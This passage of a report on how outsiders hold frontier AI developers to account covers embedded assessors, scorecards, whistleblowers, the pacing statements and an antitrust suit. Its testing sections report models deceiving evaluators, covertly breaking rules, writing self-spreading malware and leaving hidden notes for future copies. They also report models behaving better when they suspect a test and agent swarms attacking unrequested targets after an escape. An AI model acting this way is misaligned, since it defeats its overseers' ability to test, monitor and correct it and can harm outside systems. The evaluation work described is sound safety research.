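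The difficulty is that criminals can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, so that the company doesn't have to trust everyone but also can't pick its own critics. This would work better for academics than for a lone tester without an employer.

Public authorities have given outside testers only partial protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, but someone who studies whether a chatbot encourages delusions may not count as a security researcher. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI testers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the testers' problems came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

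*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group also led by Longpre, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a channel at every developer for reports of all kinds of flaws, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. The centre matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Reporting the trick to one developer leaves its competitors exposed, and posting it online also informs anyone who wants to misuse it. A centre could warn all the developers privately.

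Companies have so far preferred to run their own reward schemes. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get past its safeguards on ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had good reason to keep such a prompt secret, but the agreement also let it decide what the public learned about the weakness.

### Research access

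Anyone who downloads open weights can examine and alter a model without asking the developer, and can publish whatever they find. Their findings may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

Research into how a closed model works needs the company's help. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI to train two models not to break rules covertly. In tests, the o3 model's rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. An ordinary user could not have run this experiment because it required specially trained models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI employees co-wrote the study, so it was not an independent check on the company.

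### Testing before release

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, hack, plan laboratory work and deceive the people overseeing it. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given assessors both early versions of o3 and launch candidates.

In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic reported the advice when it launched Opus 4 that May. The company said the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had fixed this before releasing a later version.

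This is one of the best-documented cases in which outsiders objected to a model and the company released a different one. But Anthropic's own tests had shown the same underlying problem, so it might have made the change anyway. Anthropic also judged for itself whether the correction had worked.

Testing the final version of a model comes too late for some dangers. The breach of Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

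METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, had already begun to examine these surroundings. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the group access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved what METR could disclose.

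### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under an agreement with it. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face breach had alarmed the field, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving these assessors "employee-like access". Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company made the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can look at the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

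A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| Agreement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, and decides what falls within them |
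| OpenAI and Apollo | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may request redactions; special rules for what employees say |
| OpenAI and METR | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
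| OpenAI and Goodfire | Tools for analysing the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic, and the agreements at OpenAI cover narrower questions. Transluce rejects the term "employee-like" for its own access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

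The rule on internal-only models seriously restricts what Transluce can publish. Transluce could not publish results about a model like the one that escaped in the summer, as long as OpenAI kept that model internal. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which can halt a release, so the findings could affect OpenAI's decisions even if the public never sees them.

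Apollo's agreement lets it talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees may also be wary of speaking to outsiders after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

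OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The assessors also negotiated the right to describe the limits of their own work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI declined, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

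Assessors may also have to wait to publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first. A delay makes sense when criminals could exploit a flaw, but less so when an assessor doubts that a model is ready, because the company may have released it by the time the public hears about the doubt.

### What METR could tell the public

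METR's work at Anthropic is an example of such terms in practice. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Both figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding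 Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

The assessment still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. The difference matters because Anthropic treats rapid acceleration as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

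Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter to give them the missing material, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

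Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet Anthropic removed nothing. The embedded team's review had more redactions, but that team had seen raw data, whereas the earlier reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Reviewers with deeper access see more that a company may want to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open the company is.

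Outside review has also changed what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, which would improve the public record but would not change a model or delay a release.

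### Who checks the assessors

All of these arrangements depend on the company's continued consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners fails on that last point because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

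A company can influence an assessor with money. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although both accept free computing from the company they assess. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because a firm that a developer might one day buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

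Social ties are harder to remove. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would exclude some of METR's staff. But few people outside this small community know how to test a frontier model, and replacing them with unconnected testers who lack that expertise could mean missing more problems.

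METR has never claimed to be an auditor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control and companies do not make standard claims that anyone could verify. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public so that many experts can debate it. Apollo Research would instead have companies state specific safety claims for assessors to confirm or refute. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded assessment may achieve little if the findings do not influence a company's decisions.

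### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80 per cent of an evaluator's tasks as tests, the evaluator will see it break the rules in 2 per cent of them (10 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent). If it classifies only 10 per cent of its customers' tasks as tests, it will break the rules in 9 per cent of those.

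Apollo ran into this problem in early 2026, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo's joint study with OpenAI had the same weakness, because the models' awareness of testing probably explained part of their improvement.

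Evaluators have responded by relying less on staged tests. At OpenAI, Apollo will look for attempts to undermine oversight during the company's ordinary internal use of its models, and METR will search the records of a real training run. This helps because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. This approach also makes evaluators more dependent on the company, which owns the records.

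### Scorecards

Scorecards turn public evidence into a grade or rank that a journalist, customer or legislator can understand quickly. They need no access to unreleased models, and no company can block them. They work, if at all, by embarrassing the companies at the bottom and giving the others something to boast about.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, using 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and a panel of eight outside experts gave grades from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or D−.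 No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

A year earlier, Anthropic had received the best grade, a C, and OpenAI had received a D+. The indicators changed in between, so the grades are not strictly comparable, but the leaders appear to have made modest progress.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe they are. Researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it, with one point for each "yes". The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 in a year. The average fell partly because the researchers added new, harder questions and new companies, but they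 also concluded that companies had become less open, especially about training data and computing power.

The rise in 2024 is the better evidence that a scorecard can change behaviour. The Stanford team asked developers to submit reports on their own models, and each released previously undisclosed information on an average of more than 16 indicators. The 2025 results suggest that the effect may not last. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the other large developers mostly finished in the middle, where a company avoids the embarrassment of coming last without revealing much.

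Jennifer Wang and colleagues applied the same approach to promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, including outside testing and protection of model weights. The researchers turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

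A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence of security, though the company may still have had security measures. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. But a promise gives the public little protection if nobody outside the company can confirm it was kept. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they keep their commitments in a form that others can verify.

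### How weights decide a ranking

The designer of a scorecard also decides how much each part counts. For example, the designer chooses how much weight to give a company's published safety documents and how much to give its conduct, such as how quickly it fixes reported flaws.

| | Documents | Conduct | Documents count 60%, conduct 40% | Documents count 30%, conduct 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
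| Company B | 50 | 70 | 58 | 64 |

With the first set of weights, Company A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 and wins easily. With the second, Company B wins, although neither company has done anything differently. Company A leads whenever documents count for more than about 43 per cent of the score. Even equal weights, which might seem neutral, would put it ahead by 65 to 60.

The number of questions on a topic can also determine its weight. If a scorecard gives one point for each of ten questions and eight of them are about documents, documents count for 80 per cent of the score even if nobody decided that they should. A careful designer would publish the separate marks and show whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

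Scorecards tend to favour documents because outsiders can read them. Writing a thorough safety framework costs a company much less than delaying a profitable model. OpenAI and Anthropic led the 2025 safety index, and both disclosed the following summer that their agents had attacked other organisations' computers. The high grades did not predict this, but they may still have been fair relative to other companies' grades, since a company with worse monitoring might not have noticed a similar breach, or might have kept quiet about it.

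The Stanford team claims only that outsiders need information before they can hold a company to account, not that an open company is a safe one. Disclosure laws may supply more of that information. Measuring conduct directly would be better, but the simplest way, deducting points for every reported incident, would give companies a reason to stop reporting incidents.

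## Pressure from employees and whistleblowers

Employees of a frontier developer can know about a dangerous model or a failed safeguard long before any outside tester. They work with unreleased models, read internal discussions and hear the warnings that managers decide to ignore. Embedded assessors now see some of this too, but on terms the company sets.

Companies also find these employees hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. Staff do not always use this power to push for caution. Many OpenAI employees were about to sell shares in the company, and the directors they defeated included one who had criticised its approach to safety.

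Even job applicants have some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have said this. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the account reflects well on him, but the effect is plausible because so few people are qualified for this work.

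Insiders are more credible than most critics because they have seen the evidence and often give something up by talking about it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

### Four ways to speak out

Employees can sign a collective statement, resign in public, report to an authority or give information to the press.

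Signing a statement with many colleagues is the safest of these options because a company cannot easily fire hundreds of researchers at once. But statements that hundreds of people will sign tend to be mild, and they may not reveal anything new.

An employee who resigns in protest gives up more than one who objects while staying, and so convinces more people. But an employee can resign only once, and their knowledge of the company soon goes out of date. If the most cautious employees leave, the company may also hear fewer objections afterwards.

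An employee who reports to an authority can hand over confidential documents with some legal protection, and the authority can demand further documents. The public may never hear about the report, and it achieves little if the authority has no power to act on the danger.

Talking to the press is fast but has the least legal protection, and it has produced one of the clearest successes. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise. The leaked documents were hard to deny, and OpenAI gave up little by conceding.

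### From the July statement to the September resignation

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the models. They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

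The request was modest. The signatories wanted the means to slow the whole field later, such as a reliable way for one country to check how much computing power another is using to train models. They did not ask any company to slow down, or ask the government to force one to.

Several of the signatories were running the companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their names gave the statement weight, but executives can sign a request to the government without changing anything at their company. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment saying he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

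After the summer's breaches, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. By 6 September, Pachocki had gone further than the July statement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no company had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

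Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X two days later. He said that both companies were more focused on winning the race than on safety and were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

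On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted them to keep training but take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, because the others needed rivals or governments to take part.

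Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

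### Why the leaders spoke

In his essay, Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, neither of them Coxon. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face breach a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had also signed the July statement, so he was already thinking about pace, and he may well have begun the essay before Coxon posted anything.

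The summer's incidents therefore best explain why the leaders favoured a slowdown, but they do less to explain why four rivals said so on the same day, some two months after the breach. By then Coxon's posts had turned an argument among specialists into a national one. Berkowitz reports that 51 days before the midterm elections, legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. The resignation probably affected the timing and publicity of the statements more than the leaders' opinions.

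Commercial interest may have favoured the same course. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The leading company also loses much less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from one it undertakes alone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the whole thing was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control, or an election stunt.

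Legal exposure is a less convincing motive. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from Florida and from bereaved families, and a public promise of caution might have helped its defense a little. But the leaders' admissions gave plaintiffs material to quote, and publicly agreeing with competitors to do less prompted another lawsuit six days later.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Altman said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying the sale was more expensive than a post on X, but OpenAI had recently disclosed a serious breach and may have had other reasons to wait.

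### Which statements became promises that outsiders can check

| Company | What it said in September | What it had done by early December | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will admit embedded evaluators | Gave six METR staff access in October | Yes, METR publishes its findings, with redactions |
| Anthropic | Companies must slow down | Promised a 14-day wait before using new models for research, and delayed training of its next model | Only through people inside the company |
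| OpenAI | Will also admit evaluators | Agreed narrower terms with four assessors | Largely, because assessors describe their access |
| OpenAI | Agrees on pacing | Paused training of its most advanced models on 25 September | Hardly; OpenAI decides when to resume |
| Google | Direction is correct | No pause or waiting period reported | There is no specific promise to check |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | No pause or waiting period reported | There is no specific promise to check |

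Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary White House accord six AI companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and board oversight as well as outside checks. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

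Anthropic made its most specific promise on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026) adds in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the promise to cost much.

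The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer almost too inadequate for words. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six of the 14-day waits Anthropic promised would add 84 days at most, and less if its staff and older models kept working in the meantime. Six of the 60-to-90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540 days. Only the proposed law would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the danger.

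Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and a first step. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, and Amodei also argues that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China. In early December that lead was about three months for released models, much less than 360 days.

### The suit over an agreement to slow down

On 18 September, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

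The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the usual example, but customers can also lose if rivals agree to hold back a better product. Under a similar European law, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

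Good intentions do not make such an agreement lawful. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competitive bidding because it thought low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A court could reject the same defense from AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety.

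The subscribers must first prove that an agreement existed. A company may legally slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow, and Altman can say that he agreed with Amodei's opinion but did not agree to do anything. But the plaintiffs allege that the coordination began months before September (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*), and private messages could be stronger evidence than public posts. US law triples the damages in these cases. If a court found that ten million subscribers had lost $5 each, the companies would owe $150 million.

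Competitors are generally allowed to ask the government for a law together. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The July statement was such a request, so it carried little legal risk. The same companies would face much more legal risk if they promised to wait for each other.

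Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. A waiver from the Justice Department would stop the government from prosecuting, but subscribers could still sue unless Congress changed the law. If Congress instead required every developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need an agreement.

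The suit also shows that federal standing rules favour some complaints over others. Hunt could not get a court to consider whether OpenAI's models endanger Hawaii, whereas the subscribers can at least allege that they lost money, however little, because the companies became more careful.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

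OpenAI responded on 9 October, saying an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared.

The researchers give a different account, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

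Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The three researchers said that what OpenAI told people about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Even if the company meant only to punish a leak, an employee who doesn't know which message it considered a violation has good reason to tell assessors less.

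### What the law protects

California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives insiders some of the strongest protection in the United States. A developer may not punish a safety employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

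The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers such a risk while improving the model's coding is not covered. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a chatbot that worsened the delusions of thousands of separate users would probably not qualify. An older California statute protects staff in any job, but only if they report a suspected breach of the law.

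Protection also depends on who receives the report. The 2025 law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. If Korbak's account is correct, this provision would not protect his conversations with METR, although it might protect what he told his own managers.

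No general US federal law protects people who report dangers from AI. Employees can report suspected securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission and can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in large cases. This helps if a company lies to investors about its safeguards, but much less if it has told them the truth, as Anthropic did when it warned prospective shareholders of a possible catastrophe. Federal law also lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

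Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no other law. Companies could not use employment contracts to make workers give up this protection.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and the AI Office runs an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. If someone reports a breach to an authority and it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, they may go to the press. They may go to the press without reporting first if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger.

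The European rules protect reports about breaches, so they may not cover a danger that the AI Act permits. Someone who reports a model's escape during testing may have to argue about whether the Act applies to research, though they should still be protected if they make a reasonable mistake about this. Whistleblowers outside Europe face a bigger obstacle. A researcher in San Francisco can send evidence to the AI Office, but European law would do little to stop an American employer from dismissing them.

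The nonprofits The Signals Network and Whistleblower Aid support whistleblowers and help them find lawyers. A lawyer who sees the evidence first can advise an employee to take it to California's attorney general instead of a newspaper, and that choice may determine whether the company can lawfully fire them.

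## Campaigns aimed at the public, customers and investors

People who have no inside knowledge of an AI company and no grounds to sue it can still campaign against it in public. They try to draw attention to a danger so that the company faces consequences such as cancelled subscriptions, lost job applicants, reluctant investors or hostile politicians. If the likely consequences are bad enough, the company may give way.

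Campaigns can fail for several reasons. Many people who agree that a danger is serious will do nothing about it. Those who do act may have nothing the company needs. For example, a developer loses no subscription revenue when a non-paying user deletes its app. The campaign also has to threaten the company with a larger loss than giving way would, so a campaign for a suicide helpline message is much more likely to succeed than one for an end to training. Even a campaign that drives customers away won't reduce the danger if they move to a rival that takes the same risks.

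### Three appeals to stop or slow down

| | March 2023 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI |
| Until when | At least six months | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Five conditions, including independent certification |
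| Signatories | More than 1,100 at first, later over 30,000 | More than 50,000 soon after publication | More than 60 organisations and experts |
| Result | No leading developer paused | Developers carried on | No government had imposed a moratorium by early December |

The Future of Life Institute (2023) published the first appeal soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the early signatories. The companies that would have had to pause mostly did not sign. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he criticised. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

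The same institute organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, signed it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also counted five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right among the signatories. People Matters noted that Musk and other executives who had said superintelligence was close did not sign. Two weeks after the statement, Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence".

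A company could easily ignore this second appeal because it concerned systems that did not exist yet. Nobody had to withdraw a product or cancel a training run to avoid contradicting it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, described a more modest aim of giving people "social permission" to discuss the subject, and the statement may well have achieved that.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts signed the 2026 appeal, including groups that work on digital rights, labour, the environment and civil liberties (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints their demands. The signatories asked governments to ban frontier AI temporarily and start negotiating a binding treaty. They asked companies to stop at once,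 whereas the employees who signed the July statement had asked only for the means to slow down later. They also asked investors to pause funding and disclose their existing exposure.

The signatories also set conditions for ending the moratorium. Outside assessors would have to certify each advanced model before release and confirm that it could be contained and shut down. Companies would have to disclose their safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents, and look for harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains. Executives could face criminal liability. Governments would prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement, and strictly limit AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

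This appeal is the most precise of the three about how a halt would end. However, it would also cost the companies the most, because they would have to stop selling their main products. The groups published it on 29 September, the same day six companies signed the much weaker White House accord. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models four days earlier, so the appeal cannot explain that decision.

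The three appeals may still have made it easier for the companies' leaders to call for a slowdown in September 2026. But Amodei gave the summer's breach and the speed of AI research as his reasons.

### Protests

Protests about the dangers of frontier AI have mostly been small. In June 2025 about 60 people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing it of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised. That September Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and two men did the same outside Google DeepMind. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop releasing frontier models if the other AI companies did.

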